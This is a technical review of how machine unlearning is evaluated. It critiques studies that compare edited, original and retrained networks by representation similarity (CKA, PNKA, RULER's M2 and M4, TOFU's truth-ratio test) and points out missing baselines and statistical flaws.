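All nine edited models were more similar to the original than to the retrained model, which Kim and colleagues count as a failure. But an edited model starts from the original's weights, so even a perfect edit could fail this test. They have better evidence for their claim that the methods mainly change the last layer. When they applied each method to the last layer alone, the output scores were often nearly as good as when they applied it to the whole network. The features before the last layer were also very similar in the two versions. Since the last-layer version keeps the original's features, this similarity is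 another measure of how little the full edit changed them.

### The missing second retrained model

The retrained model scores 100.0 on all three datasets because it is compared with itself. In their appendix, Kim and colleagues report five runs of each method with error margins, and the retrained model still scores 100.0, with a margin of about 0.2. That margin is hard to interpret because comparing a model with itself always gives exactly 100, and CKA can't exceed 100 on this scale.

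We can't tell whether 91.6 is a good score without comparing a second retrained model to the first. If those two would score 92 on Office-Home, pseudo-labelling gets almost as close as it could. If they would score 98, it closed only 1.8 points of an 8.2-point gap.

Kim and colleagues also tested two newer architectures, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. Models edited by pseudo-labelling had an average CKA with the retrained models of 83.9 for ConvNeXt-T and 88.4 for Swin-T. Models fine-tuned on the retain set scored 86.0 and 89.6. Kim and colleagues give no score for the unedited originals of these architectures, so we can't tell whether any edit brought a model closer to the retrained one. Fine-tuning probably scored well because it changed the models little. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-T still recognised 79% of the forget images.

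### From random classes to related ones

When the 100 removed classes were chosen at random, the original and retrained ResNet-50 had a CKA of about 88 on ImageNet. Removing the classes most similar to each test dataset instead, which left fewer related classes to support the same features, lowered the CKA between the two models from 82.1 to 69.7 on birds and from 89.8 to 83.0 on Office-Home. On DomainNet, it fell only from 81.8 to 80.4.

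Kim and colleagues then removed 200 and 300 related classes. The results on birds were:

| CKA with the retrained model (×100) | 100 classes removed | 200 classes removed | 300 classes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unedited | 69.7 | 63.4 | 59.6 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 75.0 | 70.1 | 66.8 |
| DUCK | 78.2 | 74.5 | 72.2 |

Kim and colleagues take the falling scores as a sign that the two edits leave the original representation largely intact. But the original model's score falls faster than either edited model's. As the task becomes harder, DUCK's improvement over the original grows from 8.5 points to 12.6, and pseudo-labelling's grows from 5.3 to 7.2, although both edited models also end up less similar to the model never trained on the target content.

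Contrastive unlearning, which trains the network to separate forget images from retained ones in feature space, gave stranger results. Its CKA on birds was 75.9 after removing 100 random classes, 5.2 after removing 100 related classes and 63.9 after removing 200. If the low score at 100 related classes reflected a limit of the method, removing more classes should have lowered it further. The score more likely comes from the settings, which Kim and colleagues carried over from the random-class experiments without retuning.

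They also measured how useful the features were by classifying each bird photograph according to its five nearest neighbours among other labelled photographs. With 100 related classes removed, this method correctly classified 43% of photographs using the original network, 24% using the retrained one, 37% using the one edited by pseudo-labelling and 34% using the one edited by DUCK. Both edited networks could therefore still tell birds apart much better than the retrained one. This result doesn't depend on CKA, and the differences are large enough that a second retrained model would probably not change the conclusion.

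### Ten retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers

Yong and colleagues removed the airplane class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Each CKA score below averages comparisons with their ten reference models, and a perfect edit should score like the held-out retrained model.

| Model | Forget-set CKA | Retain-set CKA | Accuracy on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out retrained model | 0.800 | 0.926 | 98.7% |
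| Original, unedited | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 0.891 | 96.9% |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 0.915 | 98.4% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 0.897 | 97.4% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 | 99.0% |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.443 | 0.750 | 84.3% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0.786 | 97.9% |
| UNSIR | 0.017 | 0.044 | 27.6% |

Every edited model except Boundary Shrink misclassified nearly all the airplanes, as the retrained models did. But all seven edited models scored well below the retrained models' interval of 0.777 to 0.836 on forget-set CKA. POUR-D closed 23% of the gap between the original and the held-out model, and SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, closed 10%. SCRUB ended up farther from the held-out model than the unedited original was, even though it had the highest retain-set accuracy.

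Retain-set scores are much closer together. The original's 0.916 is inside the retrained models' interval of 0.914 to 0.936, so this score can reveal damage but can't show whether a model has been edited. Retained images probably score higher because they come from nine classes, which any competent network separates in a similar way. A forget set with only airplanes lacks that common structure, so its score depends on how each network arranges one airplane relative to another.

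Yong and colleagues print the CKA formula without centring, but they almost certainly centred the activations. A standard ResNet-18 has no negative values in its last hidden layer, so an uncentred score as low as 0.017 would be nearly impossible. Centring matters for their proof that matching outputs don't guarantee matching features. In the proof, they take a retrained model and add the same vector to the features of every forget image, choosing one that changes the features without changing the outputs of the last layer. Centring removes this added vector, so CKA on the forget set would still be exactly 1 and their main score would not show the difference that the proof relies on. Their tests of the direction of change could detect it.

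### The direction of change

For each set of images, Yong and colleagues subtracted the original model's average activations from the edited model's. They did the same for each retrained model, then took the cosine of the angle between the two differences. A cosine of 1 means the edit moved the average in the same direction as retraining. They also calculated how far each edit moved the average relative to retraining.

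| Model | Forget-set direction | Retain-set direction | Size of the retain-set shift relative to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out retrained model | 0.956 | 0.543 | – |
| SCRUB | 0.925 | −0.280 | 4.6 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.884 | −0.281 | 4.6 |
| SSD | 0.884 | −0.336 | 2.6 |
| POUR-D | 0.849 | 0.064 | 1.2 |
| POUR-P | 0.816 | 0.401 | 0.8 |
| Amnesiac | 0.767 | 0.278 | 1.8 |
| UNSIR | 0.703 | 0.144 | 7.3 |

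Yong and colleagues conclude that edited models match retrained ones fairly well on forget images but diverge from them on retained images. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, since even the held-out retrained model scores 0.956 on forget images and only 0.543 on retained ones.

The earlier toy model, with common part *c*, seed part *s* and forget-set part *f*, shows why. For the average of the retained images, we can leave out *f*. Two retrained models then differ from the original by *s*₂ − *s*₁ and *s*₃ − *s*₁. These shifts share only −*s*₁, and if the seed parts have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the cosine between the shifts is exactly 0.5. The measured value of 0.543 is therefore close to what we would expect if removing airplanes had no consistent effect on the average retained image.

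A perfect edit wouldn't move that average at all, so its cosine would be undefined. An otherwise perfect edit with a few small side effects unrelated to the seeds would have a cosine of about 0, so it would fail the retain-set test, where the retrained models' interval is 0.44 to 0.65. Low retain-set cosines are therefore not evidence against these edits.

The forget-set test is fairer because a perfect edit would score within the retrained models' interval. If *S* is the squared length of each seed part and *F* is the squared length of the forget-set part, two retrained models have an expected cosine of (*S* + *F*)/(2*S* + *F*). The measured cosine was 0.956, so *F* is about 21 times *S*, and a perfect edit would have a cosine of √[*F*/(2*S* + *F*)], or 0.955. SCRUB came close to 0.955, and the other edits fell clearly short. Even UNSIR, which ruined the network, reached 0.70, so a fairly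 high cosine is weak evidence of success.

The sizes of the retain-set shifts are more informative than their directions. A perfect edit would produce a shift of nearly 0, but SCRUB moved the average retained image 4.6 times as far as retraining did. This side effect was substantial, although it did not reduce accuracy. Part of the shift could be a uniform enlargement of the activations, which CKA ignores. Such an enlargement would also explain the negative cosine.

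All these calculations compare the two networks unit by unit, which is normally meaningless for networks trained separately. The comparison probably works here because the CIFAR-10 models started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. The held-out model's cosine of 0.956 suggests that their units remained matched. Yong and colleagues also report directions for CIFAR-100 networks that did not start from pretrained weights, which are harder to trust unless the original and retrained networks started from the same random weights.

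### Splitting the features along the retraining direction

Yong and colleagues next asked whether the remaining mismatch was concentrated along the direction in which retraining moves the average airplane features. They split each image's features into a component along that direction and a perpendicular component, then computed CKA separately for the two components. The component along the direction is a single number per image, so its CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' numbers.

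In every edited model, this part matched the retrained models less well than the rest did. Any one direction out of 512 might match badly, so they repeated the split with 100 random directions and with the 45 directions that lead from one retrained model's average to another's.

The original, POUR-P and POUR-D passed both controls. They matched unusually badly along the retraining direction and unusually well elsewhere. The other results were mixed:

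- Boundary Shrink matched clearly worse than the retrained pairs along this direction, but only moderately worse than along random directions.
- SSD also matched worse than the retrained pairs, but about as well as along a typical random direction.
- SCRUB showed a moderate effect against the retrained pairs and no convincing effect against random directions.
- Amnesiac and UNSIR matched badly everywhere, with CKA below 0.1 for both parts.

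Yong and colleagues describe the remaining mismatch as structured. The evidence supports this well for the two versions of POUR, which probably inherit the pattern from the original model. The direction is defined as the one in which the original's average differs most from the retrained models' average, so a model that stays close to the original should differ from the retrained models in the same way. For the other edits, the evidence only partly supports the claim.

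### Other layers, measures and networks

Yong and colleagues found little difference between the edits in the first three of the network's four groups of layers, except for Boundary Shrink and UNSIR, whose damage began early. The cosines between shifts were also close to zero in those layers. A check limited to early layers would therefore have passed most of the edits, along with the original model.

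They repeated the comparison with SVCCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis that first keeps only the largest principal components. The scores followed a similar pattern across layers. But in the last two groups of layers, the held-out retrained model scored lower with SVCCA than with CKA, which put its score closer to those of the edited models. An evaluator using only SVCCA would have found the edits more convincing.

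Further experiments used two more datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (200 classes), and two more models, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer. The edited models' forget-set CKA again fell below that of a retrained model. Each comparison used only one retrained model, and Yong and colleagues call the comparisons qualitative. Some edits also failed more obviously. With the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the model edited with SCRUB still classified 68% of the forget images correctly, and the one edited with SSD had only 69% accuracy on the retain set.

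They report that the larger network's features matched better overall. Sample size may explain part of this. The forgotten class in CIFAR-100 has 500 training images, while the last hidden layer of a standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 units. At those sizes, two sets of unrelated random activations would have an expected CKA of 0.80. Real features use fewer effective directions, so their CKA is inflated less, but the inflation can still make different networks look more alike than they are.

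### A different conclusion from vision transformers

*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* removed 3,000 individual images from CIFAR-100 instead of a whole class. These were 1,000 images that the model seemed to have memorised least, 1,000 that it seemed to have memorised most and 1,000 in between. The paper then compared the original, edited and retrained models layer by layer for two transformers, ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny. It tested two kinds of edit, further training on the retain set and NegGrad+, which combines that training with gradient ascent on the forget set.

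In both networks, early layers stayed very similar across all three models, and most of the change was in later layers. The change was concentrated near the end in ViT-Small and built up in stages in Swin-Tiny.

The edits did well when judged by outputs. The benchmark's main score multiplies three terms, one each for the forget set, the retain set and new test images. Each term is one minus the difference in accuracy between the edited and retrained models. NegGrad+ raised the score from 0.67 to 0.98 in Swin-Tiny and from 0.62 to 0.93 in ViT-Small. Yet the edited models' internal representations were not necessarily closer to the retrained model's than the original model's were. The benchmark paper therefore concludes that an edit can succeed without matching the retrained model internally.

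The experimental design makes this mismatch likely even if the edits worked as intended. Retrained transformers still classified about 70% of the forget images correctly, so removing the images probably had only a small effect on general features. The original and retrained models also started from the same ImageNet weights, which keeps them similar. An edit with modest side effects could easily increase the distance to the retrained model, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments. The benchmark doesn't compare retrained models with each other, so it doesn't show whether the edited models were outside the normal range of variation between retrained models.

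### AI Engram and choosing an edit by its outputs

*AI Engram* proposes an edit that requires no training. For each layer, it calculates how strongly the forget images and all the images together activate each direction in the layer's input. If Σ_f and Σ_all are the resulting tables and *W* is the layer's weight matrix, the edited weights are

*W* − α*W*Σ_fΣ_all⁺

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that also works when some directions are unused. The edit mostly removes the network's response to directions that forget images use and other images don't. The number α sets its strength.

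*AI Engram* scores outputs with the same product of accuracy differences as the transformer benchmark. A retrained model compared with itself would score exactly 1, but the retrained models in the paper score 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.985 on CIFAR-100, so the comparison appears to involve more than one training run. On CIFAR-100, SalUn scored 0.980 and two versions of the new edit scored 0.988 and 0.983, so all three matched retraining in accuracy about as well as another retrained model would.

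*AI Engram* gives no such baseline for CKA, but it shows that selecting an edit by its outputs can make its features worse. On CIFAR-10, reducing α from 1 to 0.6 raised the output score from 0.930 to 0.984 but also increased the difference from the retrained models on two other feature measures. The difference rose from 0.005 to 0.029 on dimensional alignment, which compares the main directions of forget and retain features, and from 0.031 to 0.201 on normalised mutual information, a clustering score. This trade-off didn't appear consistently on CIFAR-100.

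### When the edit and the score use the same features

Some methods directly change the same features that the similarity score compares, so part of the result is automatic. *AI Engram*'s edit suppresses the directions that forget images use most, so the edited model's CKA with the original on those images should fall. High similarity to the retrained model is better evidence, because the formula for the edit doesn't use that model.

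*POUR* has the same problem, because it edits the features that its fallback score measures. The comparison by Yong and colleagues is more informative because it is independent and uses retrained models. The two versions of *POUR* had the highest forget-set CKA of the seven edits, so editing features did help. But they closed less than a quarter of the gap, and a linear probe could recover the forgotten class more easily from POUR-P, the simpler version, than from any other edited model.

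A similar concern applies to *Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026). Yong and colleagues list it both among the methods that operate on representations and among the works that evaluate them, and two of its three authors also worked on the ImageNet benchmark. A method can improve a score by targeting what the score measures, so although there is nothing improper about developing a method and a test together, the method should also have to pass a test that its designers didn't have in mind.

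A method can get a good CKA score without editing features directly. When Kim and colleagues removed 100 random classes, DUCK, which works on features, had an average score of 86.3, and pseudo-labelling, which works only on labels, had 86.9. They had only one retrained model, so a difference this small doesn't establish which method is better.

### Which conclusions survive without a baseline

On ImageNet, networks edited with gradient ascent, random labels or SalUn had similarity scores of about 10 or less, compared with more than 80 for an unedited network. Variation between retrained models could not plausibly account for such low scores, and the edited networks' poor accuracy confirms the damage.

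An edited model can also give correct outputs while its features don't match those of a retrained model, but the strong evidence for this comes from one class of CIFAR-10 and one small network. There, edited models with almost no accuracy on airplanes and more than 96% on everything else had features far outside the range of ten retrained models. The larger studies are consistent with this finding but don't establish it by themselves.

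It remains unclear how badly the best edits do on ImageNet, but the bird photographs give a rough idea. The original model and the one retrained without 100 random classes had a CKA of 82.1 on birds, despite their different training data. If two models retrained without the bird-like classes also scored about 82, DUCK's increase from 69.7 to 78.2 would have closed about 70% of the gap to the target, compared with 28% if the target is 100. The true target could be even lower than 82, because networks trained on few birds may differ more in how they represent them. A second retrained ResNet-50 would settle the question, but would take about 78 more hours to train.

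## Comparing individual records

A deletion request from one person usually covers a tiny share of the training set, and a whole-layer score can't show whether an edit has removed so little data. Suppose an evaluator computes CKA on 10,000 records. The edited model matches the retrained one exactly on all but one record, whose activations are unrelated in the two models. That record affects only one row and one column of the table of inner products. If all records contribute equally to the table, CKA is still about 1 − 2/10,000, or 0.9998. In Yong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the interval for normal variation between retrained models was about 300 times as wide as that 0.0002 drop.

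Computing CKA on the forget records alone doesn't help if there are only one or two. Centring turns a single record's activations into zeros, which leaves CKA undefined. With two records, centring makes each model's two rows negatives of each other, so almost any two models get a perfect score.

A high overall score can also hide many poorly matched records. In *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. Such pairs typically have a CKA above 0.9 in the last hidden layer. But on a measure that scores each photograph separately, an average of 710 of the 10,000 test photographs scored below 0.85, and the two networks often classified these photographs differently. Low similarity on one record is weak evidence against an edit, because it also occurs between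 models trained on identical data.

### Similarity for a single record

The simplest score for one record is the cosine between its activations in the two models. This cosine compares the models unit by unit, so it changes if we rotate one model's activations. A rotation of 90 degrees can lower it from 1 to 0 for every record without removing any information.

The models therefore need matched seeds, so that their units start out in the same arrangement. In small networks, *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) found an average cosine of 0.993 between original and retrained models with the same seed, but 0.431 between retrained models with different seeds. Even 0.431 probably overstates how well the units match, because the units in that layer never output negative numbers. Two long lists of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a cosine of about 0.32 when their negative values are replaced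 with zeros.

Kolling and colleagues used pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA), which doesn't need matched seeds. For each record, PNKA takes the inner products between that record's activations and every other record's, separately in each model, and computes the cosine between the two resulting vectors. Rotating or uniformly scaling either model's activations doesn't change the score.

In the earlier example with four photographs, photograph 1 has the row (1, −1, 0, 0) in X and (4, −4, 0, 0) in Y, so its PNKA is 1. The other three photographs also score 1, although CKA computed over all four together is 0.86. PNKA rescales each row separately, so it does not reflect that photographs 1 and 2 have moved farther out than the others. Kolling and colleagues found that average PNKA was usually similar to CKA in real networks.

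### How RULER scores an edit

Cosma and Finke's main measure, M2, uses the cosine across models:

1. Train the original and retrained models from the same seed, then edit the original.
2. For each forget record, compute the cosine between its last-hidden-layer activations in the edited and retrained models. Average these cosines over the forget set.
3. Compute the same cosine for up to 500 retain records and take the median.
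4. Subtract the retain median from the forget average.

The retain records serve as a baseline for how much the two models differ in general. If M2 is zero, the two models' representations of the forget records match as closely as their representations of a typical retain record. Cosma and Finke interpret a negative value as a sign that the edited model still remembers the forget set.

Here is an example with made-up similarities:

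| Group | Similarity of each record to the retrained model | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain | 0.999, 0.998, 0.997, 0.996, 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Forget | 0.998, 0.997, 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.995 |

M2 is 0.995 − 0.997, or −0.002.

A related measure, M3, is the average change the edit makes in the forget records' similarity to the retrained model. A positive value means the edit increased that similarity on average.

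M4 needs only the edited model:

1. For each forget record, find the retain record with the most similar activations and note their cosine.
2. For each retain record, do the same with the other retain records.
3. Score each forget record by the share of retain records whose cosine is no higher than its own, then average over the forget set.

If a forget record's closest match has a cosine of 0.95 and four retain records have 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, the forget record scores 0.75 because its cosine is higher than three of the four. All the cosines come from one model, so rotating its representation space doesn't change the score. Cosma and Finke treat 0.50 as the value for successful forgetting, higher values as remaining memorisation, and lower values as a sign that the edit pushed the records too far away.

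### Results on ten tabular datasets

Cosma and Finke used ten datasets on subjects such as income, heart disease and credit. For each dataset, they trained small networks with ten seeds, using all the training data in every update. They removed a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the records with each of four methods: gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set, SCRUB and NegGrad+. This gave twelve combinations of method and forget-set size, with 100 results for each.

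Average membership inference accuracy was within 0.05 of chance in all twelve conditions, and the networks maintained their accuracy on the retain set. The membership inference test may not have been demanding, because the unedited networks might have passed it too. After fine-tuning, the networks were about 85% accurate on retained records and 84% on new ones, so they had probably memorised little.

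M2 was negative in every condition, ranging from −0.0008 to −0.0047, and differed significantly from zero in 10 of the 12 under a linear mixed-effects model. Such a model is necessary because the 100 results aren't independent. Each dataset contributes ten, which share the same forget set. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* gives a similar example from neuroscience, where researchers take several measurements from each neuron. Treating such measurements as independent produces too many false positives.

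The mixed-effects model splits each result into three parts:

M2 for dataset *d* and seed *s* = β + *u*(*d*) + *e*(*d*, *s*)

β is the average gap across datasets, *u* is how far a dataset's own average departs from β, and *e* is the remaining variation between seeds. The test asks whether β is zero. If *u* has variance *U* and *e* has variance *E*, the variance of the estimate of β is (*U* + *E*/10)/10. Training more seeds reduces only the second term, so ten datasets limit the precision however many networks the researchers train.

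McNabb and Murayama (2021) point out in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience* that this analysis is equivalent to testing the ten dataset averages when every dataset has the same number of results. However, the usual significance threshold for a mixed-effects model assumes many groups. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* (Kahan, Forbes and colleagues, 2016) simulated medical trials with six groups of patients and found a false-positive rate of about 8.5% instead of the intended 5%. Tests on group averages kept the correct rate.

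Cosma and Finke mention this risk and also ran a signed-rank test on the ten dataset averages. Again, 10 of 12 conditions were significant, and at a forget-set size of 10%, all ten averages were negative for every method. The small number of datasets therefore doesn't explain the result.

### Mean against median

A more serious problem is that M2 subtracts a median from a mean. In the made-up example, the forget and retain records have the same mean and the same median, yet M2 is −0.002. This happens because the poorly matched forget record lowers the forget mean, but the poorly matched retain record doesn't lower the retain median. Whenever a few records match much worse than the rest, M2 is negative even if the two groups are equally similar to the retrained model.

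The real retain records had such a tail. When Cosma and Finke subtracted the retain mean instead, most of the gap disappeared:

| Method | 1% removed: median, mean | 5% removed: median, mean | 10% removed: median, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −0.77, +0.40 | −0.97, +0.53 | −1.67, −0.17 |
| NegGrad+ | −4.70, −2.42 | −2.03, +0.33 | −1.71, −0.06 |
| Fine-tuning | −1.12, +0.13 | −1.34, −0.03 | −2.10, −0.64 |
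| SCRUB | −1.21, −0.01 | −1.22, +0.07 | −2.07, −0.61 |

The values are in thousandths, with the median baseline first. Five of the twelve gaps change sign. In a signed-rank test that pools all 100 results, the number of significant conditions falls from 12 to 3. The test treats the results as independent, so even those three are less certain than they appear.

Cosma and Finke defend using the median for the retain set because it ignores the tail of poorly matched records, which would otherwise mask the gap. They use the mean for the forget set so that every record counts, including outliers that might be traces of memorisation. Both choices are understandable, but combining them makes M2 negative when there is no difference.

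A better argument for the median is that collateral damage to retained records may distort their mean. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compared predictions record by record and found that gradient ascent and random labelling disturb retained records, especially those similar to the forget set. After they removed the digit 9 from a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy fell most on the digits that the network represented most like a 9. If activations behave the same way, the damage lowers the mean similarity of the retained records and hides part of the gap between them and the forget set. An evaluator could avoid both problems by using the same statistic for both groups and reporting retained records similar to the forget set separately.

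The strongest evidence for M2 comes from applying it to pairs of retrained models. Cosma and Finke computed it for 45 pairs on each dataset, and the 450 results centred on roughly zero, so the formula doesn't always produce a negative value. But the models in each pair had different seeds, and their average similarity was only 0.431. Similarities in that range might not be skewed in the same way as similarities clustered just below 1.

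A closer control would compare two models with the same seed, both trained without the forget set and one also trained without a few unrelated records. Neither model would have memorized the forget set, and they would probably be about as similar as an edited and a retrained model. If M2 were still about −0.001, the negative values for the edits would mean little.

### Mini-batches and stronger edits

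Most networks train on small batches of records, not on the whole dataset. When Cosma and Finke repeated the 5% experiment with batches of 128, M2 became positive for three of the four methods, at between +0.005 and +0.006. These gaps were significant and at least four times as large as the negative ones from full-batch training. For NegGrad+, M2 was −0.002 and not significant. Cosma and Finke conclude that the different batch order had invalidated the baseline, and they limit M2 to full-batch training. If the baseline were valid, the positive values would mean that the forget records matched the retrained model better than the retain records did.

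In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of an image network with the same starting weights and batches, but slightly changed one weight in one copy at the start. The copies ended up in different solutions, and reordering the units didn't remove the difference. Making the change 0.5% of the way through training had a much smaller effect. Removing records changes the updates from the start, when training is most sensitive.

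The negative M2 values may also have little to do with whether the model remembers the records. According to M3, all four methods on average moved the forget records' representations farther from the retrained model's. An evaluator can't tell from a negative M2 alone whether the edit left a trace of the records or damaged how the model represents them.

The experiments with different learning rates suggest that M2 largely measures damage. With gradient ascent on the Adult Income dataset, M2 was −0.0001 at the lowest rate, −0.0024 at the middle one and −0.0211 at the highest, even though Cosma and Finke adjusted the number of training passes to keep the total change comparable. Several other datasets showed the same pattern. If M2 mainly measured leftover memory, we would expect it to be furthest from zero at the lowest rate, because the gentlest edit should leave the most memory.

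A fifth method, Bad Teacher, trains the network to imitate a randomly initialised one on the forget records. It gave gaps of −0.003 to −0.005, which are also easier to explain as displacement than as memory.

### Nearest neighbours and faces

M4 avoids the problem of matched seeds, but 0.50 is a doubtful target. When the forget set is a random sample, the original model trained on the forget and retain records in the same way. A forget record should therefore rank about average among retain records even if the model has memorised every record, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.50 and appear successful.

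The retrained model is the one that might score differently, because it trained only on the retain records. If it memorised them, the forget records could have more distant neighbours, and its M4 score could be below 0.50. Cosma and Finke interpret scores near 0.50 in unedited CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house-number) classifiers as a sign of little or no memorisation, but that conclusion doesn't follow if the forget sets were random.

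In the main experiment, M4 averaged between 0.51 and 0.54 and was not significantly above 0.50 in any condition. Differences between datasets accounted for 89% of its variation, and within each dataset the retrained models had scores similar to the edited ones. The differences between datasets could largely come from which records happened to be in the forget set. If *n* forget records rank at random, their average rank has a standard deviation of about 0.29/√*n*, which is 0.08 for 12 records. When Cosma and Finke drew five different forget sets of 12 records from the Heart Disease dataset, they observed a standard deviation of 0.07.

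M4 can still detect large disruptions. After NegGrad+, M4 fell to between 0.03 and 0.16 in ResNet-18 image classifiers, so the edit had pushed the forget images far from the retained ones. An evaluator would need a retrained model's score to know how much of that drop was excessive.

The highest scores came from a network trained to classify the gender of people in photographs. The forget sets contained every photograph of selected people. Before unlearning, M4 was 0.94, 0.77 and 0.73 at the three forget-set sizes, and Cosma and Finke conclude that the network had memorised identities. After unlearning, most scores stayed well above 0.50, although SCRUB lowered the 0.94 score to 0.24.

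This conclusion is hard to reconcile with how M4 works. A forgotten person has no photographs in the retain set, while each retained person has about 27 on average. If the network grouped photographs by identity, the retained ones would usually have closer neighbours than the forgotten ones, and M4 would be below 0.50. A score of 0.94 means the forgotten people looked unusually similar to other people. The 1% forget set contains only about 43 photographs, probably of one or two people, who may have had typical faces for their gender.

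Cosma and Finke report no retrained model for the faces, which is necessary to separate memory from resemblance. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, include this comparison in their nearest-neighbour test. They train two networks on separate parts of ImageNet and give both a background crop, such as the water around a black swan, from an image that only the first network trained on. For each network, they guess the missing object from the crop's nearest neighbours in a third set of images. The second network's accuracy measures how often general associations between backgrounds and objects lead to the right guess, so only the amount by which the first network does better counts as memorisation. A face test could likewise compare the original network's M4 with that of a network retrained without the selected people.

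### How much a gap of 0.001 matters

A cosine of 0.993 corresponds to an angle of 6.8 degrees. Lowering it by 0.001 increases the angle to about 7.3 degrees. A difference this small can still be highly significant if it goes in the same direction on most datasets.

Cosma and Finke also report effect sizes of 0.51 to 0.96 for M2, all large by convention. These are rank-biserial correlations, which measure how consistently the gaps fall on one side of zero. If all 100 gaps were negative, the effect size would be 1 even if each gap were only a millionth. The highest value, 0.96, was for NegGrad+ at a forget-set size of 10%, where the average gap was −0.0017.

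If the baseline were sound, gaps of this size could reveal a systematic difference between edited and retrained models across many datasets, but they provide little evidence about a single request. For forget sets of 10 to 12 records, M2 varied between draws with a standard deviation of up to 0.0048, several times the typical gap. An equivalence test would also need a margin based on what such a gap means for the person concerned.

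The gaps also don't show that anyone could recover the deleted data. Cosma and Finke write that "for a black-box classifier we show no exploitable risk". They think the gaps matter because a model can pass tests on its outputs even when the removal is incomplete. They add that the risk is greater when outsiders can obtain a model's activations, for example through an embedding service, because a record's position could then help someone infer that the model trained on it. They recommend M2 for audits, not for checking each request, because it requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

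### What a test of one record would need

An evaluator could compute a record's PNKA between many pairs of models retrained with different seeds, then check whether its PNKA between the edited model and the retrained models is in the same range. Comparing the edited model with only one retrained model could miss part of the record's effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which removing one data point hardly changes the average prediction but makes predictions vary much more between runs.

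The evaluator also needs models trained with the record, to check that it made a detectable difference, which it often won't have. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images and measured how removing each image changed the error on other images. When the starting weights varied, the average p-value was 0.69, so random variation hid most of the effects, though a few pairs of images showed a consistent influence. These results concern errors, not activations, but they suggest that many single records have too small an effect for any comparison with retrained models to detect. The evaluator would have a better chance of detecting an effect by testing all of one person's records together.

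## Comparisons in language models

Information about one person may appear in thousands of a language model's training documents, most of them mainly about something else. Deciding what to leave out is therefore harder than removing a person's rows from a table, and training a second model without that information can be very expensive. For these reasons, most comparisons of edited language models use as the reference either the original model or one trained on everything except some of the data from a short final stage of training.

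### Why the counterfactual is hard to obtain

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and for some of the models it first filtered out documents about dangerous biology. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 2.3 × 10²² operations for one of these models. An H100, a common data-centre processor, would need roughly 16,000 hours to do this at 40% of its maximum speed. Nineteen counterfactual models, the number needed for a rank test at the 5% level, would take about 300,000 hours, and the leading language models are far larger.

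Finding the target documents is also difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A model trained without the flagged documents would therefore also lack a lot of harmless text.

The few documents a filter misses can matter too. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on English and Spanish children's stories and tried to keep them from learning Spanish by leaving out the Spanish stories. When even a few stayed in the data, the models' error on Spanish text dropped quickly.

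Even a filter that removes every document about the target content leaves in what the other documents imply about it. Khan and colleagues' reference models never trained on the forget questions, but they answered 77% to 82% of them correctly in the five settings of the main study.

### Fine-tuning on invented facts

TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, avoids most of these problems by using questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. *KUDA* (2026) describes the original model as a pretrained language model fine-tuned on all 200. The retrained model is the same pretrained model fine-tuned without 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Pretraining can't have taught either model about invented people, so the retrained model is a cleaner reference than an image network that starts from weights trained on the target classes.

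According to *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), a considerable share of the retrained model's answers contain correct information about the authors missing from its training data, including some that would be hard to guess. The paper suggests that the retained authors resemble the missing ones closely enough for the model to infer this information. *KUDA* treats removal as complete when an edited model's forgetting score exceeds the retrained model's. By the counterfactual standard, however, a score well above the retrained model's is also a mismatch.

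TOFU's main forgetting score compares outputs, not activations. For each question, the truth ratio compares the probability the model assigns to a correct answer with the probabilities it assigns to incorrect ones. As *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) explains, the forgetting score is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between the edited and retrained models' cumulative distributions of truth ratios. A high p-value counts as successful forgetting.

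TOFU's test treats a non-significant difference as a match, so whether an edited model passes depends partly on the number of questions. With *n* questions, the gap between the two models' truth-ratio distributions has to exceed about 1.36√(2/*n*) to be significant at the 5% level. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so the threshold is 0.30 for two forgotten authors and 0.10 for twenty. An edited model with a gap of 0.20 would pass in the first case and fail in the second. The test also ignores which question each truth ratio belongs to. If an edited model had the same truth ratios as the retrained model but on different questions, the p-value would still be 1. RSA and CKA don't have this problem because they keep the questions matched when comparing the two models.

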